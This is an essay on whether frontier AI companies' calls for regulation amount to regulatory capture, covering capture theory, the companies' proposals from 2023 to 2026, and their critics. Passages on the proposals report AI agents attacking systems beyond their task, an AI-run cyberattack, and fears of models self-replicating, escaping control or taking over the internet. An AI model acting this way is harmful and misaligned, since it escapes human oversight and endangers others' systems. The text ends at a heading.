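# Do frontier AI companies' calls for regulation amount to regulatory capture?

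## What is regulatory capture, and what would prove it?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's influence on policymakers produces policy that goes against the public interest. Economists and political scientists developed the idea by studying railroads, trucking and airlines. Since 2023, critics have applied it to frontier AI companies (those developing the most capable general-purpose AI models), such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

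The argument began in May 2023, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that the government should regulate AI and recommended an agency to license AI systems. In this debate, licensing means forbidding anyone to build or release a model without prior government permission. Critics replied that OpenAI could obtain such a licence but many of its rivals could not. Other AI companies have made requests since then, and critics have responded in much the same way. Whether the critics are right depends on the details of bills and the record of lobbying. It also depends on what "regulatory capture" means, because people use the phrase for several different accusations.

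### Stigler and the airlines

The critics' reply draws on a theory that the Chicago economist George Stigler set out in 1971. *The theory of economic regulation* argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation for themselves, and that it operates mainly for their benefit. The article never uses the words "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, but readers have associated it with the term ever since.

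Unlike a firm, a government can compel people. Stigler listed four things an industry might want from that power: cash subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products (butter producers want to suppress margarine) and legally enforced prices. Cash subsidies attract newcomers who claim a share of the money. Stigler's example was the quota on oil imports, which cost Americans about $5 billion a year in higher prices. He estimated that $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry, but existing refiners would have had to share it with every new one. Control over entry avoids that problem, and Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to seek it.

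Voters put up with this because millions of consumers each lose only a little and most never find out, while a handful of producers each have a lot at stake and can organise. ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, traces this argument to Mancur Olson, who had argued that compact groups are better at acting together than large, scattered ones.

The standard example is the US Civil Aeronautics Board. It controlled fares, routes, and how often airlines flew between two cities, according to *Economic Regulation of the Commercial Aviation Sector* (Navasarkian 2022), a short history for the Law Library of Congress. Stigler noted in 1971 that the board had not let a single new trunk line (a major long-distance airline) start up since 1938. The board also held back existing airlines. Continental spent eight years seeking permission to fly between Denver and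 San Diego, and then sued. In 1975 a Senate subcommittee under Ted Kennedy held hearings and concluded that Congress should limit the board's power over prices and entry. Congress did so in 1978, and the board closed at the end of 1984. Navasarkian reports that, by some estimates, deregulation halved the average ticket price.

Congress left the safety rules in place, though, and pilots still needed certificates after 1978. An industry can have one permit system that protects passengers and another that protects incumbents, and lawmakers can abolish the second while keeping the first.

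In a less quoted part of his article, Stigler also thought that small firms have more weight in politics than in the market. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 percent. This fits poorly with the popular version of the charge against AI companies, in which the biggest ones write the rules to the disadvantage of startups.

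### Capture that weakens the rules

Most commentators on AI still have Stigler's version of capture in mind, according to Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article, also defines capture in Stigler's words. It adds that capture is more likely where technology changes fast, where firms know more than their regulators, and where a few firms hold most of the resources. AI meets all three conditions, which makes capture more likely but doesn't show that it has happened.

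Firms can also want weaker regulation, the opposite of what Stigler described. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, distinguish two forms of capture. In entry-barrier capture, established firms obtain strict rules that keep competitors out. In corrosive capture, firms obtain weak rules, weak enforcement or no rules. Carpenter and Moss think that much of the alarm about capture in recent decades, including after the 2008 financial crisis, has been about the corrosive kind.

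One of their examples involves preemption, in which a federal law or regulator overrides state laws. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks and thrifts they supervised. The lenders still had a regulator but no longer had to follow some of the rules.

A firm that wants weak rules may still support regulation, because a weak regulator can help it avoid stricter laws. In an 1892 letter, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the courts had limited the commission's functions, so its supervision was "almost entirely nominal", yet it satisfied the public's demand for supervision and would shield the railroads from harsher laws. Scholars have quoted this letter for decades as proof of capture. Carpenter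 and Moss object that it shows only what a lawyer with a stake in the outcome predicted, not how the commission then behaved. For the same reason, a leaked email from an AI company would not by itself prove capture.

In AI policy, corrosive capture would often work through technical definitions. A compute threshold is the amount of training computation, counted in operations, above which a rule applies, so a higher threshold covers fewer models. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, and some laws exempt such models from part of their requirements. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues cited industry attempts to weaken the European Union's AI Act by raising its compute threshold and broadening its open-source exemption. Neither change is suspicious in itself. A higher threshold also spares small developers, so someone worried about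 entry barriers would ask for it too.

The remedy also differs. Repeal may help if a rule shuts out competitors, but if firms have weakened a rule, repeal removes what is left of it. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no rule or a completely new one, from weak capture, where the industry has distorted the rule but the public still benefits from it. So even a licensing law that favoured OpenAI might prevent enough harm to be worth keeping.

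### Bootleggers and Baptists

Stigler's theory explains little about people who support a rule because they think it is right. The economist Bruce Yandle filled that gap in 1983 with *Bootleggers and Baptists*. Yandle had reviewed proposed regulations for the federal government in the 1970s, expecting industries to be united against costly rules. Instead, some industry representatives feared that he would succeed in eliminating those rules.

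His explanation uses the laws that once closed American bars on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds, which made the laws respectable. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported them because they profited when their legal competitors closed for the day.

The two groups want slightly different laws. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, a 1999 follow-up, Yandle notes that bootleggers would never back a ban on *drinking* on Sundays. They care more about the details of a rule than its principle. Yandle therefore looks for signs of their influence in those details: grandfather clauses that spare existing firms, tougher standards for new plants than for old ones, and requirements to use a particular technology. His favourite example is a 1977 clean-air law that required costly scrubbers on every new coal-fired power plant, including those that burned clean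 coal. Most environmental groups celebrated the law, as did producers of dirty coal in the eastern United States.

In *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, Yandle (2024) applied the theory to Altman's Senate testimony and asked, in the subtitle, what happens when the Baptists are also the bootleggers. He wrote that Altman's appeal for regulation "may well be altruistic—who can know?" but that it also marked Altman as a potential bootlegger, since OpenAI would help set the standards that everyone else had to meet.

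This changes the theory and makes it harder to use. With Sunday closing, anyone could tell the preacher from the smuggler. When one executive makes the moral argument and also stands to profit, there is no separate group with the financial motive. Yandle's theory can explain why such a proposal attracts broad support, but it can't establish what Altman believes, and Yandle doesn't claim that it can. A mixed coalition doesn't have to involve bad faith either. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that has applied the same framework to AI safety advocates, says that such alliances "need not be cynical".

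### What counts as proof

Wei and colleagues say capture occurs when industry influence on policymakers produces a policy outcome that goes against the public interest. This definition excludes both a bad law that no company lobbied for and a good law that companies lobbied for successfully.

Carpenter and Moss set a higher bar. Anyone who claims capture should

- offer an account of the public interest that argument or evidence could show to be mistaken;
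- show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's;
- show that the industry intended this shift and acted on the intention, effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

Under this standard, neither a benefit to the industry nor a motive is enough to prove capture. The benefit may be an accident or a by-product of a rule that also serves the public. Carpenter and Moss accept that their test will miss some real cases, but they consider false alarms the more common mistake.

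The two definitions can lead to different conclusions about the same event. Suppose a company sincerely believes that open-weight models are too dangerous to allow and persuades Congress to ban them, but turns out to be wrong, so the public loses useful technology without any benefit. This is capture under Wei and colleagues' definition but not under Carpenter and Moss's, because the company never knowingly pushed policy away from the public interest. Much of the debate over whether AI executives "really mean it" therefore matters under Carpenter and Moss's stricter definition but hardly at all under Wei and colleagues' looser one.

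Stigler held that analysts should infer a law's purpose from its effects. In the early 1930s, for instance, states set lower weight limits for trucks where railroad hauls were short, which is where trucks competed most directly with railroads. But such correlations can have other explanations. The economist Roger Noll, whom Carpenter and Moss quote, pointed out that every regulation redistributes money, so a search for winners will always find some. The wording of particular laws gave Stigler better evidence. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station but only 7,000 if it served two or more, and so competed with the railroad, a difference that is hard to explain by road safety.

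Even the Civil Aeronautics Board does not clearly pass the stricter test. Carpenter and Moss call it probably the closest American case, yet they find proof that airlines deliberately caused the board's conduct "elusive". If four decades of blocked entry do not clearly meet the standard, a proposal still awaiting a vote in Congress cannot. The test helps keep historians rigorous, but it is a poor guide for a legislator who has to vote next week. Carpenter and Moss concede that practical judgments will almost always rest on inconclusive data.

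The public interest is the other weak point. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests checking whether industry pressure has made an agency depart from the laws that Congress has passed. That works for an agency with an old statute, but it doesn't help much when the dispute is over what the statute should say, as it mostly is with frontier AI in the United States.

### Four claims under one name

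Someone who says "this is regulatory capture" about an AI company may be making any of four claims.

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | The company wants a licensing law in order to shut out rivals | Internal documents, or choices that make sense only on that motive |
| Effect of a proposal | The law would shut out rivals, whatever the company intends | The bill's text, compliance costs for large and small firms, experience with similar rules |
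| Influence | The company's lobbying changed what lawmakers wrote | Successive drafts, meeting records, and some idea of what lawmakers would have done anyway |
| Outcome | A law now in force harms the public because of that influence | Proof of influence, plus measured harm against a stated view of the public interest |

Only the last of these is capture as Wei and colleagues define it, and the others can be true without it. A company may ask out of greed for a law that happens to do good, or ask sincerely for one that ruins its competitors.

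In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that the leading companies slow down together and admit independent evaluators, outside bodies that test models or audit safety practices. *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), Erick Erickson's column in The Alpena News, attacks the plan and mixes claims about outcomes, effects, motives and influence. Erickson starts with the Civil Aeronautics Board, an example of capture as an outcome. He then argues that a large company can easily absorb the fixed cost of audits while a startup can't. This is a claim about the proposal's effect, which anyone can check against a draft law. He also finds it telling that Amodei's essay omits product liability, which would cost Anthropic money, but that is an inference about motive. Finally, he says that people who own parts of Anthropic also fund the movement for AI regulation. This describes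 a possible channel of influence, but the column doesn't identify a lawmaker who changed a vote or a clause because of it. Some or all of these points may be right, but together they don't show an outcome like the Civil Aeronautics Board, because Congress had not enacted the plan.

Those who allege regulatory capture have interests of their own. Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, examined 41 regulations and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration and argued that groups that fail to get their way are more likely to call the process captured. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some corporate accusers in AI for a similar reason, and warn that the charge can be premature while lawmakers are still debating. A self-interested accusation can still be true, but a company that makes one needs the same evidence as anyone else.

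### Three explanations for the companies' conduct

The two kinds of capture would give an AI company different reasons to ask for regulation. In entry-barrier capture, the company expects strict rules to hurt its rivals more than itself. In corrosive capture, it sees that some regulation is coming and asks for a mild version, perhaps a light federal law that preempts tougher state laws, much as Olney advised the railroads to accept a feeble commission.

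The third answer, the sincere-concern reading, is that companies ask for rules because they fear the technology and cannot slow down alone. A developer that pauses by itself loses ground to less careful competitors, and the danger remains. A rule that binds everyone would solve this. But a company that wanted to shut out rivals would also ask for strict rules that bind everyone, so the request alone is poor evidence for either explanation.

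The explanations can also be true together. One bill might protect a company from newcomers by requiring a demanding licence, and free it from state laws by preempting them. A chief executive might worry about the risks while the company's lobbyists cut back every clause that would cost it money. And companies differ in what they stand to gain. Erickson names Meta, with its open-weight models, as the competitor most exposed to the rules that Anthropic wants, so we can learn very little about Meta's reasons for supporting a bill from evidence about Anthropic's.

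## What have the companies asked governments to do?

The companies have changed their requests since 2023. OpenAI first asked for licences, then for a light federal framework that would preempt state laws, and in November 2026 it proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Anthropic asked mostly for disclosure rules in 2025 and now wants the government to have the power to stop a company from training a model. The proposals also differ in whom they would bind, which matters to the charge of regulatory capture at least as much as how strict they are.

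### Altman's licences, 2023

Altman testified on 16 May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. His written testimony asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities", along with internal and external testing before release. Registration is much less burdensome than licensing because it only requires a company to tell the government what it is building.

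In his spoken answers, Altman favoured licensing. When Senator John Kennedy asked what rules he would write, Altman described a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke licences. Companies would have to meet safety standards, including tests for dangerous abilities such as a model copying itself and escaping onto the internet. Independent experts would audit the results.

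Altman gave no number for the threshold, and nobody could have worked out from what he told the senators which companies would need a licence. He said that compute would be the easiest way to draw the line, though perhaps not the best, and that the figure would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He also suggested defining the threshold by what a model can do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create a new biological agent.

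He was clearer about exemptions from the heaviest rules, saying that a new law should not stop the work of smaller companies, open-source projects and researchers, though some rules might still apply to them. He also warned against burdens that a company like OpenAI could handle but a smaller one couldn't. The exemption depended on scale and capability, so an open-weight model above the threshold would still have needed a licence.

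Later that month OpenAI published a post on the governance of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. OpenAI argued that companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below a significant capability threshold without licences or audits, and warned against applying strict standards to "technology far below this bar". It also suggested an agreed cap on how much frontier capability could grow each year. That idea got little attention at the time, but the companies returned to something like it in 2026.

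Not all other companies wanted licences. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, published a blueprint in May 2023 that proposed licensing both highly capable models and the data centres that run them. IBM's representative, who testified alongside Altman, opposed creating a new agency. Google told the Commerce Department in June that it preferred to rely on existing regulators, advised by a body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, rather than create a "Department of AI".

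### OpenAI's federal framework, 2025

By 2025 OpenAI was asking for something much lighter. In March, in response to a White House request for ideas for a national AI plan, it proposed a voluntary partnership between AI companies and the federal government. Companies that took part would work with a federal body on national security risks and in return get protection from state laws on the security of frontier models. OpenAI complained that state legislators had introduced hundreds of AI bills that year.

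A voluntary scheme differs sharply from the licence proposed in the 2023 testimony, which would bind every developer above the threshold and not only those that chose to join. In May 2025 Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before AI is released would be disastrous for the American lead. He asked instead for a single, light-touch federal framework, because he found it hard to imagine complying with fifty sets of state rules.

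In its March submission, OpenAI also asked for restrictions on Chinese AI. Its main example was DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had released a strong open-weight model in January. OpenAI called DeepSeek state-subsidised and state-controlled, compared it to the telecoms company Huawei, and warned against building on its models in critical infrastructure. It recommended that the United States and its closest allies ban Chinese-made equipment, and Chinese models that violate users' privacy or create security risks. The proposed restrictions depended on a model's origin and risks rather than a compute threshold, so they could cover a small Chinese model but not a large American one.

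Google's reply to the White House also supported federal preemption of state laws on frontier models. Anthropic's reply put more weight on government testing of models for national security risks and on tighter export controls on AI chips.

### Anthropic's framework of June 2026

Until 2026, Anthropic's main domestic request was that developers be transparent by publishing their safety procedures and test results and reporting serious incidents. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so detailed laws might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. After Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, he argued that the risks were now clear enough for binding rules.

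Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a companion to the essay, summarises a legislative proposal called the Advanced AI Framework. It has the most precise coverage rule of all these proposals. A model must pass two tests before the rules apply:

- its training took more than 10²⁵ operations;
- its developer earns more than $500 million in AI-related revenue, or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

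Training takes roughly six operations per model parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text, so a model with 100 billion parameters would cross the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model above the same compute threshold poses systemic risk, while California's 2025 transparency law sets a threshold ten times as high. Because the framework also has a financial test, a startup could train a model above the compute threshold and stay exempt until its revenue or research spending grew. A large company that trains only small models would also be exempt. The summary contains no separate provision for open-weight models.

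Developers covered by the rules would have to test their models for four kinds of catastrophic risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and the automation of AI research, which could make the other three worse. They would have to publish a safety framework, test results and regular reports on their overall risk. At least one independent evaluator would have to publish a review of that work. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft, including by insiders and foreign governments, and give a federal agency the details on request.

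The biggest change is the power to stop a release. Anthropic wants the government to be able to "block or deter" the deployment of a model that poses a significant risk of catastrophe, with fines that are tied to the developer's global revenue and rise for repeat violations. Amodei lists powers to block or reverse a release after a third party has assessed the model, and a law could grant these without making every developer wait for permission. He also compares the proposal to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, and that comparison suggests approval in advance, which would be licensing. In its summary, Anthropic adds that policymakers could start with a lighter approach and tighten it later.

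Under the proposal in his essay, either a government agency or private organisations could do the testing. Private testers would need government authorisation and would have to test models to set standards. To limit abuse, the government could use its blocking power only for the four listed risks, and the law would include protections against political favouritism.

Anthropic's position on preemption differed from OpenAI's in 2025. Anthropic opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. Even then, states would keep their power over matters outside the federal law's safety functions, such as child safety and consumer protection.

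In the June essay, Amodei also asks for tighter export controls on advanced chips and chip-making equipment, and calls two pending bills, MATCH and OVERWATCH, a good first step. These controls would hamper Chinese developers by limiting what they can buy, whereas OpenAI's 2025 request would have limited who could use those developers' models. Amodei also wants a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, faster drug approvals, and subsidies to slow job losses. He suggests long-term income support if AI permanently reduces the demand for workers, which could be funded by taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax.

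### Slowing down, September 2026

Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked for a slower pace of development, which the June framework had not included. He gave two reasons. First, AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

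His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators lasting access to its systems, similar to what employees have. These embedded evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Some banks already have supervisors embedded in this way. Anthropic committed to this step and asked governments to require it of its competitors.

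The second step is for frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei says some of this coordination would need government support because it is legally difficult. For instance, antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products. The third step, coordination with authoritarian governments, depends on finding ways to verify that they comply.

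None of this would halt training. Amodei describes pacing as taking enough time to make models safe and to let outsiders confirm that they are safe. The essay refers to "frontier" companies and doesn't repeat the June thresholds, so it is less clear which companies its proposals would cover.

Parekh (2026) recalls in *AI*, an entry in a newsletter on the industry, that Altman, Elon Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft agreed within hours. So did Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had made his own regulatory proposal in July. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI developers use, disagreed.

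### A waiting period, November 2026

Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation on 30 November, a few weeks before Democrats were due to take control of Congress. He warned that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). The outline in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole.

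The first two go well beyond the June framework. According to Parekh, a company would have to assess the risks every time it started training a frontier model or using one internally. The government, or private testers with a government licence, would test models, and internal training could be blocked as well as releases. In June the blocking power covered only deployment. The change would make a large difference to a company that wants to use a powerful model in its own laboratories without selling it.

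The speed limit, a new proposal, would require a company that finished a significantly more capable model to wait before using it to help build the next one. Parekh puts the proposed legal wait at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version, during which the new model can do safety and security research but can't work on making future models more capable. The limit is meant to slow a feedback loop in which each model shortens the time needed to produce a better one. It would not in itself stop a company from selling the new model during the wait or from doing research with its older ones.

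Under the last principle, the law would set capability thresholds and block the training or deployment of models whose safety and security had not kept up. Parekh also reports that Amodei wants the federal law to be a floor, so that states could pass stricter rules, and that he again wants tighter export controls on China.

These rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) also describes them as rules for all frontier AI companies. Part 2 defines the frontier less clearly than Anthropic did in June, when it gave figures for compute, revenue and spending. Legislators would also need a definition of "significantly more capable". Part 2 is an outline and leaves such details to later drafting, though a draft bill by Anthropic has leaked separately.

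### OpenAI's limits on capability

OpenAI had offered a way to measure capability a week earlier. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text.

To calculate it, testers give a model a text one token at a time and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁ to p_N, then

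perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20, and a lower perplexity means better predictions. A limit on capability would therefore be a minimum perplexity, which developers could not go below until they had shown that their safeguards were good enough. To compare companies fairly, everyone would have to use the same text and adjust for the different ways in which models split it into tokens.

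Pachocki argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict, or equivalently compress, a huge body of text. Perplexity directly measures how well a model does this. He published OpenAI's scores, although competitors can use them to see where the company stands.

Some kinds of progress might not show up in the score, though. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. That can make it much better at those tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so its perplexity might hardly change.

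On 30 November, the same day as Amodei's outline, Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman built a proposal around this measure. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gives human control as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable it becomes relative to people. Downes (2026) quotes its two principles, that there should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and that passing each capability threshold should require a demonstration of sufficient safeguards.

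The limits could rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. But the post doesn't say where that threshold should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, thought it amounted to saying there are no limits.

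This is a request to other companies more than to governments. Altman and Brockman want every frontier lab to make the commitment, and argue that shared rules would keep cautious developers from falling behind. OpenAI has also addressed governments, saying in a post on AI policy that time is running out for policymakers to set up lasting safeguards. Altman also proposed an international body in July and, as Constantin notes, told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI.

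| Date | Who asked | Main request | Whom it would bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Altman | Licences from a new agency, safety standards, independent audits | Developers above an unspecified capability threshold |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | Voluntary federal partnership with protection from state laws; bans on some Chinese models | Companies that join; users of the banned models |
| June 2026 | Anthropic and Amodei | Testing, independent evaluators, security rules, power to block releases | Developers above 10²⁵ operations that also meet a revenue or spending test |
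| September 2026 | Amodei | Embedded evaluators and coordinated limits on the pace of progress | Frontier companies, with other countries to follow |
| 30 November 2026 | Amodei | Power to block training, a 60 to 90 day wait, capability thresholds | Companies at or near the frontier |
| 30 November 2026 | OpenAI | Evolving capability limits, with perplexity as the measure | Every frontier lab that agrees |

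## Who calls these requests regulatory capture, and on what grounds?

In the week of Altman's Senate testimony, the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky wrote in his newsletter, Hardcore Software, that a well-placed company that begs for regulation is attempting regulatory capture. He argued that such a company believes it has a huge lead and expects rules written with its help to raise the cost of entry and define the market in its favour. Sinofsky put this down to hubris, because early leaders usually misjudge where a technology is heading. The barrier a company wins may therefore protect the wrong market. When AT&T settled its antitrust case in 1982, for example, it gave up its local telephone companies and kept its long-distance business, and neither side thought much about mobile phones.

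Later critics have added to the argument. In full, it has four premises:

1. The dangers that the companies describe are exaggerated.
2. The rules they ask for would fall hardest on smaller rivals and on developers of open-weight models.
3. The companies know this.
4. That is why they ask.

Few critics argue for all four. If a rule would burden rivals most, that is a reason to rewrite it, whatever anyone's motives. Whether the danger is exaggerated mostly affects the remedy, which is a better rule if the danger is real and no rule if it is imaginary.

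### Is the fear exaggerated?

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team and taught Altman at Stanford, made the best-known version of this claim in October 2023. He told the Australian Financial Review that some large tech companies would rather not compete with open source, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". Business Insider's *Google Brain cofounder says Big Tech companies are inflating fears* (2023) reports that he also thought lobbyists were using this fear to argue for laws that would badly damage open-source developers. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had signed a statement in May 2023 comparing the risks of AI with those of pandemics and nuclear war.

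Ng told another reporter that he had "a hard time seeing how humanity could go extinct". That explains why he doubts the warnings, but it isn't evidence that Altman or Amodei privately doubt them, since they could be sincerely mistaken.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that intelligence has nothing to do with a desire to dominate, and that if it did, Albert Einstein would have been rich and powerful (Tangermann, in *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It*). This argument applies to machines that seize power for themselves, but not to people who use AI to attack computer systems or build weapons, which is much of what Anthropic's 2026 framework covers.

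After Anthropic reported a large cyberattack that AI had carried out with almost no human oversight, a US senator called for tougher regulation. The Decoder reports that in November 2025 LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to stoke fear and shut out open models. The accusation has become harder to maintain since Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of software vulnerabilities the following year.

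In September 2026, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, still thought the fear was "becoming a panic". According to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he wanted to leave safety to the developers.

### Would the rules fall hardest on rivals?

President Biden signed an executive order on AI in late October 2023. It set out a plan for testing guidelines and required some AI companies to report to the government. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz sent Biden a letter of protest. The signers included the heads of Replit, a startup that makes programming tools, and Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, said that reporting to the government would probably make new technology harder and more expensive to develop. Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator,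 warned against "onerous regulations only the largest firms can satisfy", the Press Herald reported.

The firm's founders used stronger language. Ben Horowitz told Axios (2024) that parts of the order, including its approach to open-source software, were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture". Marc Andreessen compared the result to OPEC, the oil producers' cartel, though he left open whether officials acted out of ignorance or malevolence (Fortune's *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (2024)). The comparison is a stretch, because OPEC limits how much its members produce, while a company that has to report a training run can still carry it out. Andreessen's objection would fit the licences that Altman had proposed much better than it fits Biden's order.

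In the same period, Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, led a milder statement that more than 1,800 people signed. The signatories included Ng, LeCun, the head of Mistral, an Andreessen Horowitz partner, two people from Hugging Face, the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa and the security expert Bruce Schneier. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* accepts that people can abuse open models but argues that the same is true of closed ones. It also warns that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation could concentrate power and hurt competition, though it doesn't accuse any company of wanting that result.

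Sacks raised costs again on 30 November 2026, when he called Amodei's latest plan regulatory capture on the day it appeared. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as saying that audits and similar duties are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", most easily if they sell only one family of models. Businesses are now building large numbers of small custom models, and Sacks said the plan would not work for them at all. If an audit costs roughly the same for every model, a company that sells one model to millions of customers would hardly notice the cost, but a company with fifty custom models, each for a single client, might have to close.

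But Amodei's outline covers only companies at or near the frontier, so a small custom model would be exempt unless Congress lowered the threshold. Congress faces some pressure to do that, because VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that people can download and strip of their guardrails. Sacks's objection is therefore stronger against a law that might grow out of the plan than against the plan itself.

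The large AI companies also have advantages besides money. In July 2026 Hassabis proposed an industry-funded standards body, under federal oversight, to test models before release. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the security teams, lawyers and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process. A startup would have to acquire all of these before it could sell anything.

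### Do the companies know, and is that why they ask?

The companies surely know that rules can hurt small firms more than large ones, since Altman warned the senators about that. Their motive is much harder to show, and it is the point on which the critics have the least evidence.

In July 2023 Andreessen said that "big companies basically want a government-protected cartel", and compared them to Yandle's bootleggers. As evidence, he said that lawyers and lobbyists had largely written the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking law that followed the 2008 financial crisis, and that the biggest banks remained as powerful as before. His firm declined to give examples when Confino asked which AI companies he meant (*VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’*, 2023).

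On 29 October 2023 LeCun wrote on X that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were doing "massive corporate lobbying" and "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". The post, which DailyAI reproduces, was a reply to a fellow scientist. LeCun said that this scientist, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field who warn about AI, was giving ammunition to lobbyists who wanted to ban open research. In Yandle's terms, the scientists were the Baptists and the chief executives were the bootleggers. If the lobbyists won, LeCun expected a few companies from China and the American West Coast to control people's "entire digital diet".

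LeCun has also offered a different explanation. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* reports that he blamed the calls for regulation on the leading companies' "superiority complex", their belief that only they can be trusted to develop AI safely. Executives who believe this would be sincere in asking for strict rules. The rules might still ruin their competitors, but LeCun would then be accusing the companies of arrogance rather than scheming.

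The three men he named no longer want the same things either, so evidence about Amodei's motives is now of little use in judging Altman's. In July 2026 Jensen Huang of Nvidia rallied Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft to sign a letter supporting open weights. Three days later, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Amodei called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on chips and on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

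In October 2025, Sacks attacked only Anthropic. He wrote that it was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging startups. He was responding to an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who had described himself as "deeply afraid" of where AI was going (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

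Anyone can check Anthropic's part in the state bills against legislative records. The "strategy" is harder to verify, because a cynical lobbyist and a frightened person would both publish an essay about being afraid.

Some conservatives suspect a political motive. The journalist Mollie Hemingway said in September 2026 that the people behind the alarm about AI wanted control in "a post-Trump environment" so that they could censor others and keep competitors out for decades (LaChance (2026), in *Mollie Hemingway*). Evidence about compliance costs could help test her claim about competitors, but not her claim about censorship.

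Erickson, in a column in The Alpena News, points instead to funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which directs the giving of the Anthropic investor Jaan Tallinn, supports AI safety groups. Dustin Moskovitz, another early investor, has spent more than $1 billion on AI safety advocacy. Erickson predicts that nonprofits with the same donors would supply the experts for any new agency, and that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, would supply the evaluators. Sacks likewise called METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff".

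If Erickson is right about the staffing, Anthropic would have friends among its regulators even under a well-written law. But the ties could also have arisen because donors who already feared AI funded safety groups and invested in the company they thought most likely to be careful.

### Critics who want regulation that the companies don't write

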